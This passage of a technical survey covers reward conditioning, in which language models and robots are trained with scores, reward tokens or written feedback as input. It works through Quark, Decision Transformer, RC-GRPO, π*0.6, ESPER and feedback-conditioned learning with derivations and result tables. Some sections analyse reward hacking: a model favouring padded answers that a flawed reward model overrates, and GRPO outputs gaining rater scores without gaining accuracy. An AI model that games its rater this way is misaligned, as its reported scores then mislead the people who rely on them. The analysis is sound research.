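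Full written critiques worked better than the five labels, by 2.6 points on average. *Beyond URLs* (2025) also found that more detailed information worked better. With fine-grained information in front of each document, such as a precise quality score or a web address, a model needed 60 billion tokens to match ordinary pretraining on 100 billion. Coarse labels in the same position made no noticeable difference. Cui and colleagues' five labels clearly helped even though they are fairly coarse, so the two results are hard to reconcile. One possible reason is that Cui and colleagues saw their largest gains in maths and code, where a wrong step spoils the whole answer and a quality label may therefore be more informative.

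The first paragraph of an article often makes its quality obvious, so the model can ignore a label that repeats this information. To prevent this, Castillo and colleagues splice together segments of different documents, so that the earlier text is a poor guide to what follows and the model has to rely on the labels.

They also replace "good" and "bad" with 844 features, found by analysing another language model's internal activations, that describe the coming segment. A separate encoder processes the features, and the text can't alter its output. Their 3-billion-parameter model followed requested features more strongly than comparable open models followed prompts, and kept doing so when adversarial prompts contradicted those features. A 400-million-parameter version also beat a conventional model of the same size, trained with the same recipe. The features describe the text rather than rate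 it, so the experiment doesn't show whether a reward score would work as well in the same encoder.

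## Training in rounds on the model's own outputs

A model trained on a fixed collection of text has no examples that score higher than the best text in it. Training in rounds adds new examples, which may score higher. In each round, the developer asks the model for responses with a high score, has a rater score them, adds them to the collection labeled with the scores they received, and continues training.

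### How each round moves the limit

Suppose the scores of a language model's responses follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The developer samples a large batch of responses, sorts them by score into five bands of equal size and trains the model with one reward token per band. If the model learns perfectly, requesting the top band gives responses like the best fifth of the batch, which average 1.40, and no token corresponds to a higher average.

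The developer then samples a second batch of the same size under the top token, adds it to the pool and sorts everything again. The pool now holds many more high-scoring responses, so the top band becomes harder to enter. A third batch raises the bar again:

| Batches in the pool | Score needed for the top band | Average in the top band | Share of the original model's responses that would qualify |
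|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 1.40 | 1 in 5 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.94 | 1 in 15 |
| 3 | 1.90 | 2.29 | 1 in 35 |

Under these assumptions, the original model could have written everything the model writes in later rounds. A developer could get the same top band by sampling only from the original model and dividing the scores into narrower bands. But 3,000 samples from the original model would include only about 86 responses that good, while three rounds of 1,000 samples give 600.

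Real models learn imperfectly, so some responses written under the top token will be poor. Scoring them again also helps with this, because the model then trains on its own mistakes labeled with low scores.

### Why the scores must come from outside

The improvement in this example comes from the scores and not from the extra training. Suppose a model answers a question well 20% of the time and badly 80% of the time. It writes 1,000 answers and trains on all of them without scores. About 200 of them are good, so the training data teaches it to answer well 20% of the time, which it already does. In general, the average training update on a model's own samples is zero:

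$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y)\big] = \sum_y p_\theta(y)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(y)}{p_\theta(y)} = \nabla_\theta \sum_y p_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta\, 1 = 0.$$

Here $\nabla_\theta$ is the direction in which a training step moves the parameters. The last steps work because the probabilities sum to 1 for any parameters. A single round can move the model a little by chance, since 1,000 answers might include 212 good ones. Over many rounds these chance changes add up, and rare answers can disappear, but the answers don't tend to get better.

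Requesting a high score doesn't change this, because training still needs something to distinguish the good responses from the bad ones. If the model writes under a "high" token and the developer keeps "high" as the label whatever the result, the same formula applies with the token in the input. If the developer removes the token before training, the model's unprompted behaviour moves towards its "high" behaviour and then stops changing.

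The model can do this itself, but the outcome then depends on what it rewards. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses training in which the reward for a response is the model's own log-probability, which makes already probable responses more probable. With a KL penalty of weight 1, the ideal update squares each response's probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. The good answer above would fall from 20% to about 6%, but if it had started at 80%, it would have risen to 94%.

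*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains a model in rounds, using written feedback in place of scores. The model writes responses to a prompt that includes positive feedback, for instance that the code is correct, efficient and compact. A person or a generative reward model then writes new feedback on each response, and the model trains on the response with this new feedback as input. By Bayes' rule, the ideal first round multiplies each response's probability under the starting model by $P(c^+ \mid x, y)$, the probability that the response gets the positive feedback $c^+$, and rescales. Suppose 20% of the starting model's answers are good, and good answers get the positive feedback 90% of the time and bad ones 30%. The first round then raises the share of good answers to 43%. If each later round trains only on the newest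 responses, the next two rounds raise it to 69% and then 87%.

Luo and colleagues prove that the first round has the same ideal result as reinforcement learning with $\log P(c^+ \mid x, y)$ as the reward and a KL penalty of weight 1. By the same algebra, $t$ rounds correspond to a KL penalty of weight $1/t$. Each round therefore lets the model move further from its starting point, even though no single round looks drastic. They report that the method matched or beat standard reinforcement-learning baselines in pilot experiments.

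### Quark's loop

Quark applied the method to GPT-2 in 2022, with reward tokens:

1. GPT-2 writes a continuation of each training prompt, and a rater scores it.
2. The program sorts all the continuations collected so far by score and divides them into five quantiles, each with its own reward token.
3. The model trains on all five quantiles, in equal proportions, with the matching token in front of each prompt.
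4. The model writes new continuations under the top token, the rater scores them, and the program adds them to the pool and returns to step 2.

Step 2 re-sorts the whole pool, so the meanings of the tokens change during training. A continuation that enters the top quantile early may later drop into the third.

For a continuation $y$ in quantile $k$, with reward token $r_k$, training maximises

$$\log p_\theta(y \mid x, r_k) - \beta \sum_t \text{KL}\Big(p_0(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\Big\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}, r_k)\Big).$$

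The first term is the usual reward-conditioning objective. The second is a KL penalty that compares the new model with the original one, $p_0$, at every token. The penalty is exact because it sums over the whole vocabulary, whereas RLHF usually estimates it from the one token the model sampled.

A penalty estimated from a single token can be far from the exact value. Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, and the original model gives each a probability of 0.5 while the new one gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The exact penalty is 0.51, but the single-token estimate, $\log(p_0/p_\theta)$, is −0.59 for the first token and 1.61 for the second. In Quark's own comparison, using this noisy estimate was worse than using no penalty. Perplexity was 12.7 with the exact penalty, 13.3 with no penalty and 13.9 with the single-token estimate, and toxicity was nearly the same in all three cases.

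### Quark on toxic text

The main test used GPT-2 Large and Google's Perspective API, a commercial service that scores text for toxicity. Training took 85,000 prompts, 8,000 steps with 16 rounds of sampling, and about 100 GPU hours. The researchers then generated 25 continuations for each of 10,000 non-toxic prompts, always under the top token. They recorded the highest toxicity among the 25 and whether any of them counted as toxic:

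| Model | Average maximum toxicity | Chance of any toxic output in 25 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.527 | 0.520 | 11.31 |
| DExperts | 0.314 | 0.128 | 32.41 |
| PPO | 0.218 | 0.044 | 14.27 |
| Quark | 0.196 | 0.035 | 12.47 |

DExperts steers GPT-2 with two extra models during decoding. A larger GPT-2 computed the perplexity. Quark reduced toxicity the most and disrupted the text less than PPO did. On creative-writing prompts, which were not in the training data, Quark had a 1.8% chance of producing any toxic output, compared with 4.8% for PPO.

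Perspective supplied both the training scores and the test scores, so the human ratings are an important check. Three raters judged each pair of continuations. On the original kind of prompt, they rated Quark's text less toxic than GPT-2's in 21% of comparisons and more toxic in 7%. Quark and PPO tied on toxicity at 12% each, though raters found Quark more fluent in 28% of comparisons and PPO more fluent in 18%. The paper nevertheless describes Quark's text as rated less toxic than that of every baseline. On the creative-writing prompts, Quark's text was rated less toxic than PPO's in 15% of comparisons and more toxic in 8%. The researchers lacked the compute to repeat training with enough random seeds for reliable error bars. The improvement over GPT-2 is too large for that to matter, but the advantage over PPO is less certain.

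Quark was also tested on reducing repetition in generated text, this time with eight quantiles. Alone, it received a lower overall human rating than unlikelihood training (2.77 out of 5 against 3.00). Combining the two methods raised the rating to 3.87.

### Which parts of the loop matter

The researchers changed one or two parts of the loop at a time and measured toxicity on validation prompts. Diversity here is the number of distinct three-token sequences divided by the length of the text.

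| Where new samples come from | Quantiles used in training | Average maximum toxicity | Perplexity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model, top token | All | 0.194 | 12.72 | 0.83 |
| Current model, random token | All | 0.286 | 12.40 | 0.84 |
| Original GPT-2 | All | 0.291 | 12.53 | 0.80 |
| Current model, top token | Top only | 0.115 | 21.92 | 0.66 |
| Current model, no tokens | Top only | 0.263 | 14.19 | 0.77 |

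The third row is the closest to training on a fixed collection, since the samples always come from the original model. Even so, it achieves most of the reduction in toxicity, from GPT-2's 0.527 (on the test prompts) to 0.291. Sampling from the improving model, conditioned on the top token, lowers toxicity further to 0.194. More frequent sampling also lowered toxicity for the same number of training steps.

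Training on the top quantile alone gave the lowest toxicity but much stranger and less varied text, which the paper attributes to overfitting. This is the paper's strongest evidence for keeping the bad examples. However, the last two rows are hard to reconcile. A model that only ever trains with one token can't learn anything from that token, so the runs with and without it should have given similar results. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

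Using more quantiles lowered toxicity further but made the language slightly worse. The drop in toxicity fits the bell-curve example, where a narrower top band has a higher average. The best tenth of a batch averages 1.75, compared with 1.40 for the best fifth.

### Losing the ability to request a score

Zheng, Zhang and Grover (2022), in *Online Decision Transformer*, ran a similar loop on simulated robots. They first trained Decision Transformer on recorded attempts, then let it act with the requested return set to twice an expert's. The robot usually fell short, so before training on each attempt, the program relabelled it with the return the robot had achieved. Without relabelling, performance soon stopped improving and remained poor.

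On a dataset from a half-trained hopping robot, the average score rose from 67 to 98 after 200,000 steps of practice. On seven other locomotion datasets, the score rose much less or not at all. The total gain across all eight was 50 points. A rival algorithm gained 6 points in total but had started from a higher level, and the two finished about equal.

Before the practice, requesting a higher return from the hopping robot produced a higher return, up to a fairly high level. Afterwards, nearly every request produced the same good performance. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the model had concentrated on a single way of behaving. This is fine for a developer who only wants the best result, but it removes the control over return that mainly distinguishes reward conditioning from ordinary reinforcement learning.

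Quark largely avoided this. Toxicity fell in all five quantiles during training, but at any point a lower-reward token still produced more toxic text than a higher-reward one. One likely reason is that Quark keeps every sample and trains equally on all quantiles. The Online Decision Transformer, by contrast, starts practice with only the best recorded attempts and discards the oldest one whenever it adds a new one, so poor attempts become scarce.

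### Reward tokens inside reinforcement learning

Reward tokens can also aid reinforcement learning instead of replacing it. *RC-GRPO* (Zhong, Zhai and colleagues, 2026, a different group from Panacea's) trains models to complete tasks by calling software tools over several turns. A typical task is to move a file into an archive folder and then search it for a keyword. The reward is 1 if the model makes all the essential calls and leaves the files in the right state, and 0 otherwise.

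They start from GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that makes several attempts at each task and compares them with one another. In a group of $G$ attempts, attempt $j$ has the advantage

$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon},$$

where $R_j$ is its reward, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes attempts with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable. If all the attempts succeed or all of them fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that task.

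When a model is consistent, all the attempts in a group often get the same reward. With five attempts per group and a 90% success rate, 59% of groups have identical rewards. At a 99% success rate, 95% do. Fine-tuning on expert demonstrations, the usual preparation for GRPO, makes a model consistent in this way, though its consistent answers can also be wrong.

RC-GRPO first fine-tunes the model on equal numbers of successful and failed attempts, each marked with a "high" or "low" reward token. During reinforcement learning, the program then draws one of the two tokens at random for each attempt in a group. Suppose the model succeeds 90% of the time after "high" and 10% of the time after "low". Half of all attempts then succeed, and only 6% of groups have identical rewards. Zhong and colleagues prove that the expected variance of the rewards within a group is at least

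$$\frac{G-1}{G}\,p(1-p)\,\Delta^2,$$

where $p$ is the probability of drawing "high" and $\Delta$ is the difference between the success rates after the two tokens. If the model has never learned what the tokens mean, $\Delta$ is zero and so is the guarantee.

More variance doesn't automatically mean more learning, though. Suppose every attempt after "high" succeeds. In a mixed group, these attempts all get positive advantages, but nothing separates the better ones from the worse ones. By the zero-average formula, the updates to the "high" behaviour again cancel out. The model can learn from such a group how to succeed after "low", but this helps the "high" behaviour only indirectly, through the shared parameters. It also gradually makes "low" an inaccurate description of the attempts that follow it, and only the KL penalty counteracts this.

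### What the tokens added

Zhong and colleagues tested every combination of the two stages on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark of tool use, with "high" requested where the model used tokens. The appendix confirms that the test set has 80 tasks, so the percentages convert to whole tasks:

| Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | Qwen2.5-7B | LLaMA-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert attempts only | Ordinary GRPO | 48.75% (39 tasks) | 35.00% (28) |
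| Expert attempts only | GRPO with tokens | 46.25% (37) | 35.00% (28) |
| Both kinds, with tokens | Ordinary GRPO | 73.75% (59) | 46.25% (37) |
| Both kinds, with tokens | GRPO with tokens | 85.00% (68) | 48.75% (39) |

Adding tokens only during reinforcement learning did not improve either model, as expected when $\Delta$ starts at zero. Qwen gained 29 tasks overall, 20 from the conditioned fine-tuning and 9 from the tokens in the second stage. LLaMA gained 9 from the fine-tuning and 2 from the tokens, and a difference of 2 tasks out of 80 could easily be chance. Even Qwen's gain of 9 tasks from the tokens is less than two standard errors.

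The larger gain came from fine-tuning, but the comparison was uneven. The conditioned version trained on 1,440 examples for five passes and the expert-only version on 720 for two, so the conditioned version processed five times as many examples. The failed attempts in its training data came from Qwen, so Qwen learned to recognise its own mistakes while LLaMA learned to recognise another model's. This may be why Qwen gained more. The batch sizes listed for the second stage also differ, at 256 for GRPO with tokens and 64 for ordinary GRPO.

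The evidence for the mechanism is weaker still. Zhong and colleagues report that the gap between the largest and smallest advantage within a group averaged 3.58 late in training for the full method and 3.46 for ordinary GRPO after the same fine-tuning. But with five attempts and rewards of 0 or 1, the gap within one group can't exceed 2.5. If the code uses the usual sample standard deviation, a gap of 3.58 results from comparing the largest advantage in a group with one success to the smallest in another group in the batch with one failure. The reported gap is therefore probably a poor measure of variety within groups.

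The test set may also contain tasks closely related to those in the training set. The benchmark has four categories of 200 tasks, and related versions of a task share a number across categories. The paper says it kept all versions of a task on the same side of the split, which should put 20 tasks from each category in the test set. The actual counts are 18, 23, 17 and 22, so the model may have trained on related versions of some test tasks. This would help all the fine-tuned models, so it matters most for the comparison between Qwen, at 85%, and the best commercial model tested, Claude Opus 4.5, at 61.25%. The experiment did not train Claude on the benchmark's tasks.

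### A robot that learns from its own attempts

The largest recent use of training in rounds with a score as input is *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$*, a model that the robotics company Physical Intelligence trained in 2025 to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. It combines a language model with 4 billion parameters that also processes images with another 860 million parameters that produce movements. Its score input is ordinary text, either "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative".

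A second network, the value function, estimates how many steps remain until the task is finished. Suppose it estimates that 100 steps remain and, ten steps later, that 80 remain. The estimate has fallen by 20 in ten steps, so the robot has saved ten steps and its advantage over that stretch is +10. The program labels an action "positive" if its advantage exceeds a threshold for the task. It also labels all corrections by human operators "positive", assuming that these experts make good corrections. As in text pretraining, some examples have no label.

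In each round, the robot attempts the task, people mark each attempt as a success or failure, and the developers retrain the value function on all the data collected so far. They then relabel the data and retrain the robot's model. As the robot improves, the value function predicts better results, so an action has to be better to count as "positive". Re-sorting the pool in Quark has the same effect.

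The developers restart both networks from their pretrained versions each round but keep the accumulated data. They found this helped prevent drift, though they think continuing from the latest version might also work. Quark addresses drift with its KL penalty.

Two rounds of 300 attempts each, without human corrections, raised the number of T-shirts and shorts folded per hour by 50%. For box assembly, the rate fell after the first round and then doubled after the second. On the hardest tasks, the full method more than doubled the rate and roughly halved the number of failures. A separate test targeted one mistake, folding a shirt with its collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot succeeded 97% of the time.

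The developers also trained PPO and advantage-weighted regression on the same data, and both did much worse on the laundry task. PPO works best on attempts the current model has just made, but here it had to learn from a mixture of old and new ones. The comparison therefore shows that score-as-input makes good use of stored attempts, which are hard to collect with real robots. PPO might not lose if fresh attempts were easy to generate, as they are for text.

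The system still depends on people to judge attempts, step in and reset the scene. Outside checks are also limited. *RePO-VLA* (2026) notes that the official code and trained models were unavailable when it was submitted, so it used an open-source reproduction. It compared its own method with only the part of the system that learns from labelled attempts, without the repeated practice, and concluded that neither was better overall.

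## What the model learns from the score

Whether the score enters as digits, a reward token or a vector, a model that fits its training data perfectly ends up with the same probabilities. Bayes' rule gives them:

$$p(y \mid x, r) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\; p(r \mid x, y)}{p(r \mid x)}.$$

Here $p(y \mid x)$ is how often response $y$ follows prompt $x$ in the training data, and $p(r \mid x, y)$ is how often that response gets the score $r$. The denominator is the same for every response, so it only rescales the result. The formula also works for several scores at once, as *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows for agents with more than one reward.

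A reward model always gives the same response the same score, so $p(r \mid x, y)$ is 1 for responses that score $r$ and 0 for all others. Requesting $r$ amounts to drawing responses from the training data and throwing away those with a different score. The remaining responses keep their relative probabilities, and a response that never occurs in the data has probability zero whatever score the user requests.

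Suppose the training data holds three kinds of answer to one prompt. Plain answers make up 70% and score 0.5, and careful ones make up 25% and score 0.8. The other 5% are padded with filler. These should score about 0.4, but the reward model gives them 0.95 because it treats length as a sign of thoroughness.

| Requested score | Plain | Careful | Padded | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
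| None | 70% | 25% | 5% | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| 0.75 or more | 0% | 83% | 17% | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| 0.9 or more | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.95 | 0.40 |

Requesting the moderate score removes the plain answers and improves quality, but also more than triples the share of padded answers. Requesting the higher score produces only padded answers. The model is correct in both cases, because padded answers are the text that goes with 0.95.

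Training only requires the model to predict which text comes with which score. It doesn't teach the model to aim for high scores, and the model doesn't need to learn why the reward model scored the padding highly, or whether the padding deserved it.

RLHF with a KL penalty has a similar formula. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) argues that it is also a form of Bayesian inference, with the pretrained model as the prior and human preferences as the evidence. RLHF weights each answer's prior probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, which grows with the score $r$, whereas reward conditioning weights it by 1 or 0. With $\beta = 0.1$, the model would give the plain answer above 7% of the time, the careful one 49% and the padded one 44%. So RLHF also favours the reward model's mistake, but it has no setting for requesting a score of about 0.8.

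### From whole responses to single tokens

A language model writes one token at a time, before anyone can score the response. *Reinforcement Learning with Token-level Feedback for Controllable Text Generation* (2024) rewrites Bayes' rule for this case. With a requested score in place of the paper's attribute, it becomes

$$p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}, r) = p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\;\frac{p(r \mid x, y_{\le i})}{p(r \mid x, y_{<i})}.$$

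The fraction measures how much the new token changes the chance that the finished response will score $r$. Suppose "Certainly" opens 90% of the padded answers, 20% of the careful ones and 10% of the plain ones, or 16.5% of all answers. After that word, the chance of a padded answer rises from 5% to 27%, a factor of about 5.5. Requesting 0.9 or more therefore raises the probability of "Certainly" from 16.5% to 90%.

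Once the text is clearly a padded answer, the fraction is close to 1, so even a perfect model can become less sensitive to the score over a long response.

### High scores that came from luck

The score in the training data reflects the response and anything else that affected the rating. Suppose an agent has a risky option that scores 1 with probability 0.3 and otherwise 0, and a safe option that always scores 0.8. Both are equally common in the data. Every example with a score of 1 is a risky one, so

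$$p(\text{risky} \mid 1) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.3}{0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 0} = 1.$$

An agent asked for 1 always takes the risk and averages 0.3, whereas an agent asked for 0.8 would get 0.8 every time. More data doesn't help, since the formula already assumes an unlimited amount.

Choosing a better request isn't always enough either. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, construct a case where no request works. In one version, a good action succeeds 90% of the time but makes up only 10% of the data, while a bad action succeeds 10% of the time and makes up the other 90%. Each action therefore accounts for 9 successes in every 100 examples. An agent asked for success picks each action half the time and succeeds 50% of the time, although always picking the good action would succeed 90%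 of the time.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that the method does work under three conditions:

1. From every starting point, at least a share $\alpha$ of the training examples earned the requested return.
2. The environment is nearly deterministic, so that the result of an action differs from its usual result with probability at most $\epsilon$.
3. The program lowers the request by each reward as it arrives, as Decision Transformer does.

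For a task of $H$ steps, the average return then falls short of the request by at most

$$\epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2.$$

If nothing is random, $\epsilon$ and the shortfall are both 0, so requesting the best achievable return gives the best achievable behaviour. This result assumes a perfect fit to unlimited data. With limited data, the possible error still grows as $\alpha$ shrinks, and $\alpha$ can shrink exponentially as tasks get longer.

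They tested this on a simulated point that moved at random, with a reward of 1 inside a goal area and −1 in a ring around it. Few if any of the random paths earned a positive total, and the return-conditioned models never learned to earn one. The same models did well when the reward rose gradually towards the goal, though another algorithm did better. Return-conditioned models also generally can't join the good part of one attempt to the good part of another, because each attempt is labelled only with its total reward.

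### Conditioning on the average result

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, trace the problem to what the score reveals about the environment. If an agent gambled and its recorded score is 1, the gamble paid off. Training on such examples teaches the agent to act as if gambles always pay off. Paster et al. prove that an agent trained this way can reliably reach a goal only if knowing that the goal was reached gives no extra information about how the environment responded to the agent's actions.

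Their remedy, ESPER, groups attempts by what the agent did and labels each with the average return of its group. In the example above, every risky attempt gets 0.3, whether or not it succeeded, and every safe one gets 0.8, so the better option now has the higher label. ESPER also solves Brandfonbrener and colleagues' case, where the labels become 0.9 and 0.1.

With complicated tasks, nobody can list the groups by hand, so ESPER trains one network to form them and another to predict what the environment does next. Training penalizes the first network whenever its groups help the second one predict, which reduces the information about luck in the groups. The groups must also contain enough information to predict the agent's actions, because otherwise the first network could put everything into one group.

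Paster and colleagues tested ESPER on a simplified version of 2048, a sliding-tile puzzle in which new tiles appear at random. ESPER won 81% of its games, compared with 57% for Decision Transformer and 70% for a strong conventional algorithm. Decision Transformer did no better with 5 million frames of data than with a twentieth as many. On Connect Four, ESPER won nearly every game, but the size of its lead is unclear because Paster and colleagues report Decision Transformer's best average as 0.8 in one place and no more than 0.2 in another. ESPER needs a good model of the environment, and they warn that its training is sensitive to the settings.

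### Why one scored answer avoids the problem

When a reward model rates a single complete answer, nothing is random after the language model has chosen its tokens, and the only reward comes at the end. This exactly satisfies two of Brandfonbrener and colleagues' three conditions. The third, coverage, fails if no training answer to a similar prompt earned the requested score. This can happen when the reward model scores answers to some prompts higher overall than answers to others.

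A reward model's errors are a separate problem from luck. The reward model gives the padded answer 0.95 every time, so averaging repeated ratings wouldn't expose the error. Luck makes the achieved score fall below the requested score, but with a consistent error the two can match even as quality drops.

Luck affects the score when the score depends on more than the prompt and response. Paster and colleagues list conversation among the real-world tasks that involve chance. A user may thank the model for a guess that happened to be right, and a tool call may fail because a server was down. Human raters also add noise, as do generative reward models that sample their critiques.

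Suppose the true quality of responses follows a bell curve centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and a rater adds random noise of the same size. Responses rated 2 then have an average true quality of 1, because the rater scored many of them too high. If the developer instead averages the scores of four independent raters, responses labeled 2 have an average true quality of 1.6. Running the same tool call several times and averaging the results would help in the same way. This is harder for conversations, because several real or simulated users would have to respond to the same reply.

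### When the model ignores the score

The ideal formula assumes that the model has learned all the information the score carries about a response, but training encourages this only weakly. With five equally common score bands, knowing the band can lower the loss on a response by at most $\log 5 \approx 1.6$ in total. Over 300 tokens, that is about 0.005 per token, a tiny part of the usual loss. Learning grammar and facts lowers the loss much more. A web address is a richer label because it can reveal topic, style and author together. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that putting one in front of each document made perplexity fall faster during pretraining.

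A label helps even less when the rest of the input already implies it. *LangForce* (2026) demonstrates this with a robot model meant to follow written instructions. Across 24 simulated tabletop tasks, the ordinary model succeeded 47.8% of the time, and one that never received the instructions succeeded 44.6% of the time. The training and test scenes were so similar that the model could usually infer the task from the camera image alone.

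Decision Transformer's actions can depend very little on the requested return. In *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024) trained it on a simulated four-legged robot with widely varying returns, and it overshot every target they tried. In the first attention layer, most of the attention went to the robot's state and little to the return. The researchers added a separate attention step in which the model can attend only to returns, and also used each return to scale and shift the other vectors. The gap between requested and achieved return shrank by 54.9% on simulated robots and 34.4% on Atari games. Low attention is only indirect evidence that the return has little effect, because a token that gets little attention can still affect the output strongly, but the smaller gaps suggest that the diagnosis was broadly right.

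Adding more score tokens may not help. *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* (2026) removed redundant returns from the input and found that performance improved and attention was more concentrated on recent steps. It offers the change in attention only as a possible explanation for the improvement.

### Length and style as substitutes for quality

A model that does use the score will use whatever text features go with it, and features such as length are easier to learn than correctness. The clearest evidence comes from Luo and colleagues, who tested their feedback-conditioned model on MATH500, a selection of 500 MATH problems, with four kinds of feedback in the input:

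| Requested feedback | Correct answers | Responses with code | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully positive | 68.5% | 22.7% | 605 |
| Correct, but verbose | 61.1% | 46.3% | 722 |
| Correct, but with superfluous code | 53.9% | 74.3% | 659 |
| Fully negative | 17.1% | 55.6% | 1,442 |

The negative feedback called the response incoherent, incomplete and disorganised. It didn't mention length or code, yet responses generated with it were more than twice as long as those generated with positive feedback and more than twice as likely to contain code. When the feedback said the answer was correct but included superfluous code, accuracy still fell by almost 15 points. This is probably because code and wrong answers often occurred together in the training data, so the model learned to produce them together. A single score would hide this kind of association, because nobody could see which features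 it represented.

Training in rounds can amplify a bias in response length. When Luo and colleagues requested feedback that praised conciseness, the responses got shorter over time and the loss became unstable. They suggest that short responses earned praise for being concise, which made the next ones even shorter. Without the length-related requests, responses grew steadily longer.

### Scores between the training examples

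A user may request a score that is rare in or missing from the training data. If the model has learned a smooth relation between score and text, it can interpolate. But if most training responses score 1 or 3 and the user asks for 2, the model might write responses that score about 2, or it might write a 1 half the time and a 3 the other half, and the average score would be about 2 in both cases.

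In *Decision Transformer Interpretability*, Joseph Bloom reports that a small Decision Transformer interpolated poorly. The model moves through a grid where hitting an obstacle scores −1 and reaching the goal scores up to 1, with less for slower routes. The curve of achieved against requested score was S-shaped instead of straight. In a reply to a reader's questions, Bloom says that requesting 0.3 tended to produce about 0.8.

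Low positive scores were scarce in the training data. Bloom also points out that obstacles move at random, which makes it hard to reach the goal in an exact number of steps, but one commenter objected that random delays don't necessarily change the average. Language models may interpolate better or worse than this model, since generating text is very different from choosing among three moves on a grid.

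### What happens inside the model

Bloom's work is also the most detailed study of how a requested score affects a model's internal computation. His model has one layer and two attention heads, and it takes two tokens as input, one for the requested score and one for the current view of the grid. He removed the normalisation steps so he could add up each component's contribution to the choice of move.

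The score's embedding pushed directly towards moving forward rather than turning right, by about 1.13 per unit of score. But the model picks its move at the position of the grid token, so the score matters only once attention has carried it there. Bloom then replaced one component's output at a time with its average:

| Component removed | Requested score | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| First attention head | −1 | The agent entered the goal from above, which it normally avoids at this score |
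| Second attention head | 0.9 | The agent walked into obstacles |
| Feed-forward layer | −1 | The agent approached the goal from the left |

So the model had learned several separate rules that combined the score with whatever was in front of the agent, rather than a single rule for doing well. One rule came from an accident in the data format, which coded obstacles as 6 and the goal as 8. An obstacle's input value was therefore three quarters of the goal's, and early versions of the model avoided both.

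Bloom calls the analysis a proof of concept rather than rigorous evidence, and he chose the training settings partly to make the model easy to interpret. His follow-up, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a Gridworld Agent*, studied a memory task and reported no well-understood circuits yet. Chen and colleagues had earlier trained Decision Transformer to predict returns as well as actions. The model updated its prediction during an episode and attended to the decisive events, so such a model can learn what leads to a reward when it is trained to predict that reward.

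No published study seems to trace a reward score or reward token through the layers of a language model. Researchers have compared the outputs of models trained with and without reward tokens, as in RC-GRPO's ablation, or changed the score's position in the input. *MindFlow+* (2025) reports that its customer-service model worked better with the score between the conversation and the reply than with the score at the front. The paper attributes this to attention between nearby tokens but doesn't test that explanation.

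The closest evidence from inside models comes from pretraining with labels. *Beyond URLs* trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict one of three quality levels from a model's internal vectors. Such probes can show whether a model represents the quality of a text, but not how it uses a quality label in its input. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) probed models trained on artificial languages and found that those trained with labels were worse at inferring the label from the text. Learning to infer the label helps a model less when the label is always provided, which is another argument for leaving the score out of some examples.

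Researchers could directly test what an open model has learned from the score by running the same prompt with a high and a low score, copying the internal vectors from one run into the other layer by layer, and measuring when the response changes. Repeating this with responses of equal length would help show whether the model had learned anything beyond length. *ALIGN* (2026) studies a related question in robotics, which is how a label that marks good and bad actions enters the part of a robot model that produces movements.

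### Feedback in words

Written feedback can separate judgements that a single score merges. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, ranks training methods by how much of the feedback they keep. It ranks conditioning on full critiques highest and reducing a judgement to one number lowest. Words also have meanings before training starts, whereas a new reward token has none. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* relies on this and describes its method as querying the model's existing understanding of the feedback.

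However, understanding the wording of the feedback doesn't seem to be enough for a model to respond to it. Luo and colleagues told Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a ready-made assistant, to expect each of the four kinds of feedback in the table above. Its accuracy stayed between 76% and 78%, even when the expected feedback was fully negative. They trained their own model from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, using scored examples of its own work, and it learned to respond to the feedback. The trained model's best accuracy was still above the base model's 63.8%, so also training on bad answers did no obvious harm.

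Across five maths benchmarks, training on a fixed collection raised average accuracy from 27.0% to 28.8%, slightly below the 30.4% from training only on correct answers. Training in rounds reached 38.7%, compared with 38.4% for GRPO. Later in training, the rater gave GRPO's responses higher scores, although they were no more accurate. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that their method avoids exploiting the rater, but it might just optimise less strongly for the rater's scores.

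None of this shows that words work better than a number as input, because neither baseline gives the model a score. GRPO uses scores for training updates, and the other baseline uses correctness to select data. The rater, GPT-5-nano, wrote a critique and a score for every response, so a version conditioned on the score alone would have been an easy control to add.

Written feedback also has weaknesses. The survey warns that models may learn to follow critiques indiscriminately, including wrong ones. Real users also write less carefully than professional reviewers. When GPT-5-nano imitated casual user comments, average accuracy was 2.5 points lower than with reviewer-style feedback, though still well above the base model. Detailed feedback makes the coverage problem worse, because few training responses to a hard prompt will have received entirely positive feedback. Luo and colleagues expect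 the model to combine what it learned from mixed reviews, such as correctness from one and brevity from another. But the Bayes formula, with feedback in place of the score, guarantees the right result only for feedback that occurs in the training data.

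## Choosing the score to request and testing whether the model follows it

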